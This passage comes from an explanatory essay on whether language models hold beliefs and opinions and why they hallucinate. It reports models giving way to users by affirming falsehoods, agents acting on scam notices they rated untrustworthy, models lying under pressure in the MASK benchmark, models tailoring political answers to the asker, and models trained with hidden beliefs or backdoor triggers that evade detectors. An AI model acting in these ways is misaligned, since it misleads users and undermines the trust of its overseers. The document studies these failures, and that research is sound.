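They tested five claims: that the Earth isn't flat, that the Apollo landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid rather than Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 isn't 5. They tried eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model can't really know anything, exploited earlier concessions, and criticized the way the model was arguing, rather than offering evidence about the Earth or Spain.

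Every model eventually gave way. Appeals to the relationship were enough for the older ones, typically within three to eight turns. One DeepSeek model declared the Earth flat after the user asked it to be "vulnerable". Some of the newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these appeals but gave way to philosophical arguments. They conceded that their confidence only reflected their training data, then that they couldn't independently check their own reasoning, and finally that they had no grounds for rejecting the claim. A person can end this argument by saying that they can't refute it but two and two are still four. According to Sokol and colleagues, no model did that at the point where it gave way.

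The result is weaker than "every model" suggests. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it did so in any of five runs, and they don't report how often it happened. They also grouped suspending judgment with endorsing the falsehood. A patient philosopher could probably get many students to suspend judgment about arithmetic in a seminar, and those students would still check their change correctly afterwards. The researchers didn't test people, so we don't know how much the models differ from them.

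The study also has no equivalent of the flight plan. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, it described ships that recede without dipping below the horizon and a sun that circles like a lamp. Its view may have changed, or it may have been telling a story the user had asked for. Some prompts told the model to state the falsehood plainly and without caveats, so obedience is a serious alternative explanation. An interpretationist can say that the model kept its belief and wanted to please the user. On the dispositional account, the result shows that the model's disposition to assert the truth is fragile, but shows very little about its other dispositions. A representationalist would want to know whether anything inside the model changed when it gave way, which Sokol and colleagues suggest as future work. The result looks most damaging to the idea that models have beliefs if beliefs must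 respond to the world, because nothing the models were told was evidence about the shape of the Earth.

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) compared how 16 models responded when a user's message expressed a belief about a fact. Larger models tended to go along with the message less than smaller ones did, and models trained to follow instructions less than those without that training.

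### Acting on claims they distrust

A model can also act against its stated view without changing it. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices. Some were requests for passwords or payments, and others contained false information about schedules, places or procedures. The model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked it to do what the notice required, and the model had simulated tools for tasks such as sending payments and changing calendars.

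The models acted on between 27% and 99% of the notices they had rated 3 or lower. Gemini-3.6-Flash, the most cautious model, refused every request for passwords or payments but carried out 48% of the requests about schedules and similar matters, even though it had given those notices an average rating of 1.7.

The models may have acted on notices they distrusted because they were told to. An assistant who thinks the new meeting room is a mistake may still put it in the calendar if the boss insists. Kanaan and colleagues tested this by having the user just forward the notice and ask the model to handle it appropriately. The models then acted on 27% of the notices they distrusted, down from 67%. Much of the gap between the models' ratings and their actions therefore came from the request, and an interpretationist can explain that part by a strong desire to comply.

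In another test, which is harder to explain away, adding obvious signs of a scam to the notices lowered the average rating by almost a full point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. If the rating expressed a belief that guided the model's actions, harmful actions should probably have fallen further. On the dispositional account, this counts against treating the rating as the model's belief. It is less of a problem for representationalists, because the rating is only an output, and a different internal estimate could have guided the model's actions.

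Four of the five models were fairly small, and the researchers didn't separate silent compliance from compliance with a warning. The models also couldn't check many of the false schedules. Anyone who thinks belief depends on contact with the world would want to know how the assistant behaves when it can call the organizer.

When the study's researchers left out the credibility question, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. Asking a model what it thinks of a claim apparently makes its opinion influence its next action more. This is a problem for other tests, such as Smolin and Wilder's, in which the model was told to give its reasoning first. Their results may overstate how coherently models act when nobody prompts them to think.

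### Probabilities that break the rules

Smolin and Wilder asked whether one number could predict a model's answers about one event. A stricter test asks whether its numbers for different events fit together. For any two events, the rules of probability require that

p(A) + p(B) = p(A and B) + p(A or B)

If a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to rain tomorrow, 0.4 to wind, and 0.3 to both, it must assign 0.6 to at least one of them happening to be consistent. If it answers 0.7, no consistent set of probabilities fits its answers. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* used identities like this one and found that models' judgments were often incoherent, with systematic deviations similar to those in people's judgments.

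Incoherent probabilities can lead an agent to accept bets that are sure to lose money. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that assigns 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to another when exactly one of the two must happen. If it considers those fair prices for tickets that pay 1, it will pay 1.1 for the pair and get back exactly 1 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If a model gives 0.6 in one chat and 0.5 in another, each chat might still be coherent on its own, but the mismatch counts against the idea that a single believer is behind both. If both numbers appear in the same chat, that chat is itself incoherent.

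Bayes' rule says how a degree of belief should change with new evidence. Take a patient with a 30% chance of a disease and a test that comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 20% of healthy ones. After a positive result, the probability should be

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

Filbry and colleagues tested how models update on evidence in games of 20 Questions and in made-up worlds of proteins with invented names, where a model couldn't have memorized the answers. Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models got exactly the right result in the simpler protein worlds, and when they could run code, they came close even where no exact formula was available.

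A representationalist could object that getting the right answer doesn't require a belief, since a calculator also gets sums right. A model that runs code to work out how confident it should be may be solving a probability problem rather than revising a belief. But people also calculate probabilities when the numbers are awkward, and the result becomes their belief if they go on to rely on it.

The relationship between ability and consistency is less clear than Smolin and Wilder's results might suggest. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger models broke the rules of logic and probability less often. But *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026), which used multiple-choice questions in which every option was correct, found that size alone didn't make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics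 did, although it also increased logical failures.

None of this alone rules out belief, since people break the same rules and still have beliefs. As *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out, a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs, in the sense that its actions fit them, even if those beliefs don't form a valid set of probabilities. For dispositionalists and interpretationists, then, mild incoherence mainly makes it less clear how strongly the model believes something. It matters more to a representationalist who adopts Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence criterion, though even that criterion allows for degrees.

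### Reading truth from a model's activity

All these tests rely on what models write or choose. A probe tries to bypass this. To build one, researchers run a list of true and false sentences through a model. As the model processes "Rome is the name of a country", each word produces long lists of numbers, one list for each layer of the model. The researchers keep the list for the last word, usually from a late layer, because information in these models flows forward and only the last word's numbers can reflect the whole sentence. They then train a small program to predict "true" or "false" from those numbers alone, without seeing the sentence. The simplest kind calculates

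p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x is the list of numbers and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b. If the probe also works on sentences it hasn't seen, the model's activity must contain something that goes along with truth.

A probe that separates true sentences from false ones may be detecting something other than truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that probes that did well on simple sentences failed on negated ones. They then trained new probes on all the original sets of sentences, including the positive versions of the test sentences, and added negated sentences about companies. These probes were right only 53% to 60% of the time on negated scientific facts.

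They also tested a cleverer method, which doesn't require anyone to label sentences as true or false. It takes pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat" and rewards a probe for giving the two sentences probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that add up to one and aren't both near a half. Formally, it minimizes

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

A probe can get the best possible score, zero, by giving 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did almost exactly this in two of the three layers they examined, giving positive sentences an average of at least 0.97 and negated ones an average of less than 0.04. These probes were 50% to 57% accurate, close to chance.

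Even an accurate probe might not be reading the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The man can forecast prices accurately by reversing his uncle's predictions, but these forecasts aren't his uncle's beliefs, and his uncle doesn't use them to buy shares. In the same way, a probe may turn a model's activity into correct answers that the model never uses.

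Later work overcame some of these failures. *Truth is Universal* reports a probe that separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. Friedman and Duede's *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) summarizes the paper as finding one pattern in the model that tracks truth in general and another that is sensitive to whether a statement is affirmative or negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements could easily mix up the two. Mendozza and Søgaard's *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) then tested models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. Large models did well on accuracy, and changing their activity along the probe's pattern reliably changed their behavior, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied data worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate.

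On a representationalist view, this is some of the best evidence so far that models have beliefs. A dispositionalist should be interested mainly in the result about use. Interpretationists don't need any of this evidence, and it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks belief requires contact with the world.

But probes are still unreliable where they would be most useful. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tried failed, particularly when comparing true and false answers given in the same role. The earlier finding that a probe's readings barely changed during role-play therefore looks less secure, because it may depend on the probe used.

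These tests are also hard to check because nobody has an independent record of what a model believes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, came closest to creating one. He trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and checked for those beliefs in their written reasoning and their behaviour on new tasks. Every detector that relied on internal activity or the probabilities of words did much worse on these models than on models simply told to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning did better, but partly because Cooney had chosen models whose hidden beliefs were visible there. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

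Smith and Chughtai (2025) consider models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger phrase. Such a model might be carrying out a deception, which requires beliefs and goals, or it might just have something like a conditioned reflex. Smith and Chughtai think that for current models there may be no fact that settles which description is right.

### Why internal findings need behaviour

Friedman and Duede think researchers are wrong to start by looking for beliefs inside models. Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and build her whole case on it, without believing it. In court, her acceptance plays nearly the same role as a belief, guiding what she says and fitting with her other claims. But unlike a belief, it depends on the situation, so she wouldn't rely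 on it when deciding whether to lend the client her savings.

A state of acceptance inside a model could pass Herrmann and Levinstein's tests much as a belief could. A probe trained on labelled sentences can't distinguish the two, because the labels only mark which sentences are true. To separate them, Friedman and Duede propose changing the practical stakes while keeping the evidence fixed, then changing the evidence while keeping the stakes fixed. A belief should respond mainly to the evidence, whereas an acceptance can change with the stakes.

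Smolin and Wilder's experiment offers models bets that pay 2, 4, 9 or 19 points for every point at risk, while the patient's file stays the same. For the strongest models, one number predicted the decisions at all these stakes, as one would expect of a belief. But the points had no value outside the experiment, and a model might pass this test without holding the belief, just as a lawyer might argue consistently in court for a claim they don't believe.

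Friedman and Duede, borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, say that someone who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would never guess that flight exists. Biologists had to see birds fly before they could ask what feathers contribute. Friedman and Duede say a model's surroundings are the conversation, so researchers should vary its instructions, the kind of request, the available tools and the text so far. They cite work by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked models about issues such as banning single-use plastics and also had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models read documents or debated the question, their stated views shifted and their choices shifted accordingly.

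That is a fair criticism of probes used alone, and Friedman and Duede don't say that studying a model's internals is worthless. But behavioural evidence used alone has a similar weakness. When DeepSeek's model declared that the Earth was flat, its words were equally consistent with a changed belief and with pretending to please the user, and more conversation of the same kind would be unlikely to show which it was. A researcher could take probe readings before and after the model gave way, then ask it in the same conversation to plan a flight from Sydney to Santiago. If the route still crossed the South Pacific and the reading hadn't changed, pretence would be a much better explanation.

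## Whether models have opinions on contested questions

An opinion is a stance on a question that facts alone can't settle, such as whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Economists can study what such a wage does to employment, but people who expect the same effects may still disagree about whether higher pay for some workers is worth fewer jobs for others. A model could therefore believe all the relevant facts about wages without having an opinion on the minimum wage.

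Accuracy can't be the test on contested questions, so researchers have to look at whether a model's answers have the features of an opinion. A person with an opinion on the minimum wage will usually give the same answer next week or when the question is reworded, can offer reasons for it, and takes roughly consistent positions on related matters. The reasons also have to affect the answer, so someone who supports a minimum wage of 4,000 francs because employers can afford it should hesitate at 8,000. On the basic requirement of stability, Sokol and colleagues cite work by Moore and colleagues, who found that models answered reworded and translated questions fairly consistently on simple factual topics but less so on controversial ones.

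### Where a stance can come from

Pretraining text can tilt a model's answers. *MillStone* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which researchers pretrained models on politically slanted text and the models' answers shifted. Post-training is another source of slant, because raters reward answers they like and developers write rules about how to handle politics.

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) considers post-training the more likely source of the left-of-centre lean that many studies report. Two findings support this view, but neither is decisive. Earlier researchers placed models near the political centre after pretraining and further left after post-training. However, a model that answers at random also lands near the centre, and *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites findings that surveys don't work on models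 fresh from pretraining, because their answers vary too much with the phrasing. Barmettler also found that Chinese and Western models gave similar answers to the same questions in German, but companies in different countries may have trained on much of the same web text.

The wording of a question and what users reveal about themselves can also produce or change a model's stance. Most of the debate about measurement is over how to separate these influences from any stance the model would take without them.

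### What a questionnaire measures

In the best-known early studies, from 2023 and 2024, researchers gave chatbots tests designed for people. Some used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that scores respondents on an economic axis (left to right) and a social one (libertarian to authoritarian), based on whether they agree or disagree with 62 propositions. Others used opinion polls and compared the models' answers with those of American voters. The models mostly came out left of centre.

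The quiz offers four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no way to abstain. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), researchers gave each option a letter, measured the probability that the model assigned to each letter, averaged over two orderings of the options, and scored the most likely one. If the four probabilities were, hypothetically, 0.22, 0.26, 0.28 and 0.24, the model would score as "agree", just as it would if that answer had a probability of 0.95. If the software always picks the most likely option, repeating the question will produce the same answer and won't reveal that the model is nearly evenly split, though a small change of wording might. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which covers eight models in 14 languages, reports that wording, language and answer format could all change a model's position, and concludes that running a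 questionnaire once isn't enough.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that rephrasing questions as yes-or-no questions significantly changed models' answers in English, German and Polish.

These problems matter more because the answers models tick often don't match what they write when nobody gives them options, as Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) report in *IssueBench*, citing earlier work. A model that ticks "agree" may write a balanced summary when it has no options to choose from. The researchers therefore collected real requests for help with writing, such as "write a blog about", and combined 3,916 of them with 212 political issues in three framings, making about 2.49 million prompts. They tested eight models from late 2024 on a sample of these prompts.

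With neutral framing, each model took the same stance in at least half of its responses on over 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of 212, staying neutral on 69 of them and leaning for or against on the other 111. The list includes 25 issues, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, on which few people want balance. Without those, GPT-4o-mini still leaned on at least 86 of the remaining 187. So free text removes some of the stances that multiple choice produces, but far from all. A slanted blog post may not express an opinion, though, because blog posts usually argue for something and a ghostwriter can write one without agreeing with it.

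Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, compared the formats directly, using posts by politicians from 23 countries. A model answered five multiple-choice questions about each post, wrote a reply to the politician, and wrote a comment to share with the post. In 1,460 of the 2,000 cases examined with Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small model, at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed. The reply and the comment both matched the majority answer in only 714 of those 1,460 cases (48.9%).

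That seems to count against the idea that Gemma has opinions about these posts. But when Osman and colleagues read 30 of the mismatched cases closely, they found that the model had often taken a side weakly or with qualifications, said it lacked context, or replied to a side issue. People do all of these things too. Some leanings also persisted when the format changed. GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest model they tested, consistently supported 42% of posts by Russian opposition politicians and opposed 2%, while it supported 4% of the ruling party's posts and opposed 17%.

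### From questionnaires to ballots

Barmettler tested whether models' political lean on a questionnaire carries over to their votes on actual referenda. Barmettler first compared 66 models with 184 elected members of parliament on 67 questions from Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches Swiss voters with candidates. All the models clustered slightly left of the parliamentary centre. Eight leading models then voted on 48 national referenda held between 2021 and 2026, after reading a short official summary of each.

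These eight models agreed slightly more with the Social Democrats than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, by 4 percentage points, but more with the Centre party on the referenda, by 22 points. A model's position on the questionnaire also didn't predict which side it would take on the referenda, though eight models are too few to rule out a modest connection.

Barmettler suggests that models accept progressive principles but reject particular policies, though the Smartvote questions also include particular policies, such as a minimum wage of 4,000 francs. The comparison also changed from individual politicians' answers on a four-point scale to parties' official yes-or-no recommendations. Barmettler's other suggestion seems more plausible. Left-wing parties more often recommended change, so a model that tends to vote no will look centrist whatever the proposals contain. Grok 4.20 voted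 yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at nearly the same rate. A very cautious voter might do that on principle, but such a voter probably wouldn't hold 45 separate opinions.

Posing the same referenda in Switzerland's four national languages directly tested whether the models' votes were stable. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in every language on 98% of the referenda, Claude Opus 4.6 on 94%, and Mistral Large on only 50%. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer many of the questions in Romansh.

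GPT-5.4 voted as someone with settled views would. But it also sided with the winners in 98% of the referenda, so it may have been recalling results rather than judging proposals, and a remembered result would be the same in any language. Barmettler found that models did not match the outcome significantly less often for votes held after their release, but this check was small, with only eight such votes each for two of the models, for instance.

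### Who seems to be asking

A model's answers may also depend on who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the 500 questions from American polls that most divided Democrats and Republicans. When the models had no information about the asker, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

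Törnberg and Schimmel also had the models guess which answer the asker wanted. When they had no information about the asker, the models guessed the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time. When asked separately who the asker might be, they usually described a researcher, a pollster or an academic. So part of the lean that earlier studies reported may come from models tailoring their answers to the kind of person likely to ask them political survey questions.

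The added sentence was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question". Some of the shift may have occurred because models treated this as an instruction to answer as a Republican would. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) sets out a better design, which separately varies the user's identity, the user's stated opinion and the role assigned to the model. As Törnberg and Schimmel point out, people also adjust their answers to the interviewer. That does not mean they have no opinions, but a pollster could learn little from a respondent who changed sides on half the questions.

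### What developers tell models to do

Developers now write down how a model should respond when asked for its view. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to give balanced information on political questions and generally to avoid volunteering political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. Companies that build products on Claude can change this default.

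OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, and users and developers can override most of its guidelines. By default, the model should help people reach their own decisions without steering them. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) goes further and counts it as bias when a model presents political opinions as its own. The company tested its models with about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics with five political slants each, and found that when bias appeared, personal opinion was among its most common forms. It estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users show signs of political bias, partly because few conversations are about politics.

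Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested whether models help opposing sides equally well, using 1,350 pairs of requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, found equally good help in 94% of pairs for its own answers, 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 89% for GPT-5's and 66% for Llama 4's. Two other models, including GPT-5, gave broadly similar results as judges. These scores are consistent with Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 leaned left on questionnaires, because a model could help both sides equally well and still agree more with one.

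### Whether declining shows that there is no opinion

A model that declines to give an opinion may still have one, just as a judge who won't discuss abortion at dinner probably has a view on it. One of the traits Anthropic has trained Claude on concerns sensitive topics and reads, "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion". That rule covers only what Claude says, so a model could follow it with or without a stance.

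Refusals also vary for reasons unrelated to the issue. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to vote on 98% of Barmettler's referenda when it had only the short German summary, but on 13% when it had the full booklet. Osman and colleagues found that post-training raised the share of neutral answers in one Gemma model from 3% to 22% but hardly changed agreement among its remaining answers, so the training seems to have made the model more reticent without making its stances more consistent.

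Forcing a model to answer doesn't show whether it has an opinion, since a model with no view will still choose an option. Better evidence comes from tasks that could reveal a stance without asking for one, such as drafting a budget or choosing which arguments to include in a summary. If a model declines to answer and shows no leaning in anything else it does, there is no reason, on the dispositional account, to attribute an opinion to it.

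### One policy, five questions

Suppose a researcher puts the Swiss minimum wage to a model in five separate conversations:

1. Switzerland should introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Agree or disagree?
2. Switzerland should not introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Agree or disagree?
3. What do you think of a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month?
4. I run a restaurant and vote conservative. Should Switzerland introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month?
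5. Write a voting recommendation on the proposal for a local paper, for whichever side has the better case.

If the model agrees with both the first and second statements, it probably just tends to agree. If it supports the wage except when the restaurant owner asks, its stance depends on who is asking. If it gives a balanced summary in reply to the third question but otherwise supports the wage, it probably has a leaning that it tends not to state unprompted.

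Supporting the wage all five times would be weak evidence that the model has an opinion. A model that tossed a coin each time would give the same answer all five times on 1 policy in 16 (2 × (1/2)⁵). The researcher therefore needs to test many policies, and should also change details that ought to affect the answer. If the wage rises to 8,000 francs, or new evidence shows heavy job losses, a model that supported the original proposal for the reasons it gave should become less supportive. If it repeats the same answer with the same reasons, its consistency is hardly a sign of a considered view.

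### Only echoes of training?

A sceptic can accept a perfect result on all these tests and still argue that the model is only repeating other people's opinions. On this view, the model has learned how supporters of a minimum wage write, and raters have rewarded some sentences of that kind over others. The model earns no wages and employs no one, and nothing happens to it if the policy fails.

The usual reply is that human opinions have causes too. Someone who grew up in a family of trade unionists may support the minimum wage largely because of that upbringing, and it is still her opinion. Sokol and colleagues note that people hold on to their deepest commitments mainly because these support their identity and sense of meaning, and only secondarily because of evidence. If opinions had to be caused by evidence alone, few people would have any.

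The reply answers the claim that a stance can't be an opinion because training produced it, but it doesn't show that models are like the trade unionists' daughter in other respects. Models do more than repeat memorized text, but Millière and Buckner take seriously the suspicion that they do well on cases close to familiar examples and fail on more distant ones. A researcher could test whether this is true of opinions by asking about a policy that nobody has debated, such as a minimum wage that rises and falls with each town's rents. The daughter could work out her view from what she already cares about. A model that could do the same, and reached the same view in German and in Romansh, would have a good claim to an opinion wherever it had learned its principles. Mistral's votes don't support such a claim, because something unrelated to the proposals makes it say no in one language and yes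 in another.

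## What a false answer is and why training produces confident ones

A chatbot's answer to a question of fact can simply be false, while its answer on the minimum wage is open to argument. Suppose a tourist asks a local when a bridge opened, and the local says 1931 when it was 1932. If she believed it was 1931, she made an honest error. If she knew it was 1932 and wanted to mislead the tourist, she lied. If she didn't know or care, and only wanted to sound like someone who knows the city, she was bullshitting, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word.

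Errors, lies and bullshit all depend on what was going on in the speaker's mind. Whether an answer is a hallucination depends only on the statement and the facts, so the word leaves open whether the answer was an error, a lie, bullshit or none of them.

Lies and bullshit can also happen to be true. If the local wrongly believes the bridge opened in 1931 and says 1932 to mislead the tourist, she has accidentally told the truth. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt as saying that bullshit need not be false, because what the bullshitter misrepresents is what he is up to.

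Researchers define "hallucination" in different ways. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent definition, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) mentions the same disagreement. One common alternative definition counts any statement that neither the training text nor the prompt supports. By that definition, a model that correctly guesses a stranger's birthday has still hallucinated.

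### Whether chatbots are indifferent to truth

Others besides Wachter and her co-authors have applied Frankfurt's term to chatbots. The usual argument is that a model is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they come from training it to write convincing text, and it produces truths only because true sentences are often convincing.

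Frankfurt also thought that bullshitters try to deceive their audience about what they are doing, which something without intentions can't do. Some philosophers therefore distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves this deception, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. Critics usually accuse chatbots of soft bullshit.

Fisher (2024) replies that a lack of concern for truth still isn't enough to make something a bullshitter. The wind has no concern for truth either, but it isn't bullshitting when it makes a "shhh" sound in the trees, because it isn't saying anything. If a model has no intentions, it may not be saying anything either. To avoid this problem, she proposes that a system engages in "mindless bullshitting" if it answers a factual question with a claim that it hasn't assessed for truth or falsity.

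Fisher gives the example of asking ChatGPT, in October 2023, to describe the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident. ChatGPT placed it at a garden party in the summer of 1992 and described Major emerging soaked and smiling. A month later, it answered the same request by saying there was no record of the event. Fisher wondered whether ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but notes that other users could still get false stories from similar requests.

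On her definition, a system bullshits when it generates text without any check, but not when it checks its claims against a source, even a bad one. This seems sensible, since people who repeat what they read in an unreliable newspaper aren't bullshitters. It also means that the same chatbot can bullshit when it answers from its weights and stop when it looks something up. Routledge (2025) rejects the charge more thoroughly in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, arguing that it has implausible implications and that talk of bullshit is counterproductive in education.

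The other half of the argument, that training only teaches models to be convincing, fits pretraining better than post-training. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training reduces some errors that models pick up from their training text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But post-training rewards truth imperfectly, partly because, as Müller and colleagues point out, human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with their own views.

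Models also have some information about when they are likely to be wrong. Saurav Kadavath and others, cited by Müller and colleagues, found that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers. A system whose workings had no connection to truth couldn't do that. But this doesn't by itself refute the charge of bullshitting, because a model's uncertainty may not affect what it writes. A local who can tell that she is guessing, and still says "1931" in her usual tone, is a better example of a bullshitter than one who can't tell.

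### How MASK separates lies from errors

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the speaker was lying, so a test of honesty has to compare what a model says with what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this using about 1,500 situations that give a model some reason to state a falsehood. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in these situations, including requests to invent statistics, to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and to stand by an earlier false statement.

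One of the claims in MASK is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The true rate was 11.4%. The researchers put the model under pressure to deny the claim and record its statement, S. In separate prompts, they ask about the claim neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they treat the shared answer as the model's belief, B. The test then makes two comparisons:

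- Honesty: does S match B?
- Accuracy: does B match the truth?

A model that wrongly says the rate was below 5%, both when asked neutrally and under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. If it gives the correct rate when asked neutrally but denies that rate in a press statement, it has an accurate belief and counts as lying.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in early 2025. Among the ten whose figures they list, the share of situations in which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Those models are now old, but comparing their accuracy with their honesty is still useful. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training computation (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty tended to fall (−0.60), so a test that counted only correct answers would have shown steady improvement.

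Like any test for lying, MASK assumes that its subjects have beliefs. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the debate over whether models do, and settle for a practical definition of a belief as an answer the model gives consistently when it isn't under pressure. If its answers vary without pressure, they record "no belief" and don't count a lie. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai would be recorded as "no belief."

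This is a fairly thin kind of belief. It is close to the dispositional account, but it covers only dispositions to answer questions, and there is no evidence like the flight plan that the model relies on the claim for anything else. Someone who thinks that models have no beliefs can accept every number in the study and say instead that models under pressure often write things that they contradict when asked neutrally.

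The intention to mislead is also hard to establish. Ren and colleagues designed the situations to create this intention but didn't check for it separately. When they took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its earlier statement had been true, its answers matched their verdict in 83.6% of cases. We would expect this if the model had lied and then admitted it, but also if it had only been playing a role and then stopped.

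A model can get a good honesty score by being evasive, because dodging a question doesn't count as a lie. In the study, no model was openly honest in more than 46% of situations.

### Why accurate training text still produces errors

Most people who get a false date from a chatbot haven't pressured it to lie. Training text contains mistakes, but Kalai and colleagues proved in September 2025 that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every sentence in the text were true. Their revised paper appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

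A system that can't tell true statements from false ones can't reliably produce only true ones. To make this precise, we can divide a finite set of plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The training text is a sample from a distribution, p, that contains only valid statements. After pretraining, the model writes each statement x with probability p̂(x). Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to statements in E.

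Now imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half the items are valid statements drawn from p, and the other half are errors picked at random, each with equal probability. The model can take this test without any extra training: count its answer as "valid" if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and "invalid" otherwise. Let err_iiv be the share of items that it gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues proved that

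err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The last term, δ, is a measure of miscalibration. It takes all the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, adds up how often the model writes them, and compares this with how often they occur in p:

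δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A = {x : p̂(x) > 1/|E|}

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model wrote the statements in A too often overall, scaling their probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training rewards such improvements.

The factor of two can be derived by considering each way a model can fail the test. If the model accepts a false statement as valid, it writes that statement with a probability of more than 1/|E|, while the statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate when writing as to its error rate on the test. If the model rejects true statements, it gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model must give the statements below the cut-off, taken together, as much probability as they have in p. The true ones can receive at most |V|/|E| of it, so the rest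 goes to false statements.

Take 1,000 people who are equally likely to come up but whose birthdays don't appear in the training text, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for each of them. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. Each statement has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the cut-off of 1/364,000, so the model labels everything invalid. It is right about all the errors and wrong about all the true statements, which makes err_iiv equal to 1/2. No statement is above the cut-off, so δ is zero, and the bound is

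err ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 99.7%

The model's actual error rate is also about 99.7% (364/365). If it had learned every birthday perfectly, err_iiv would be zero and the bound would not limit the model's accuracy.

### Birthdays that appear once

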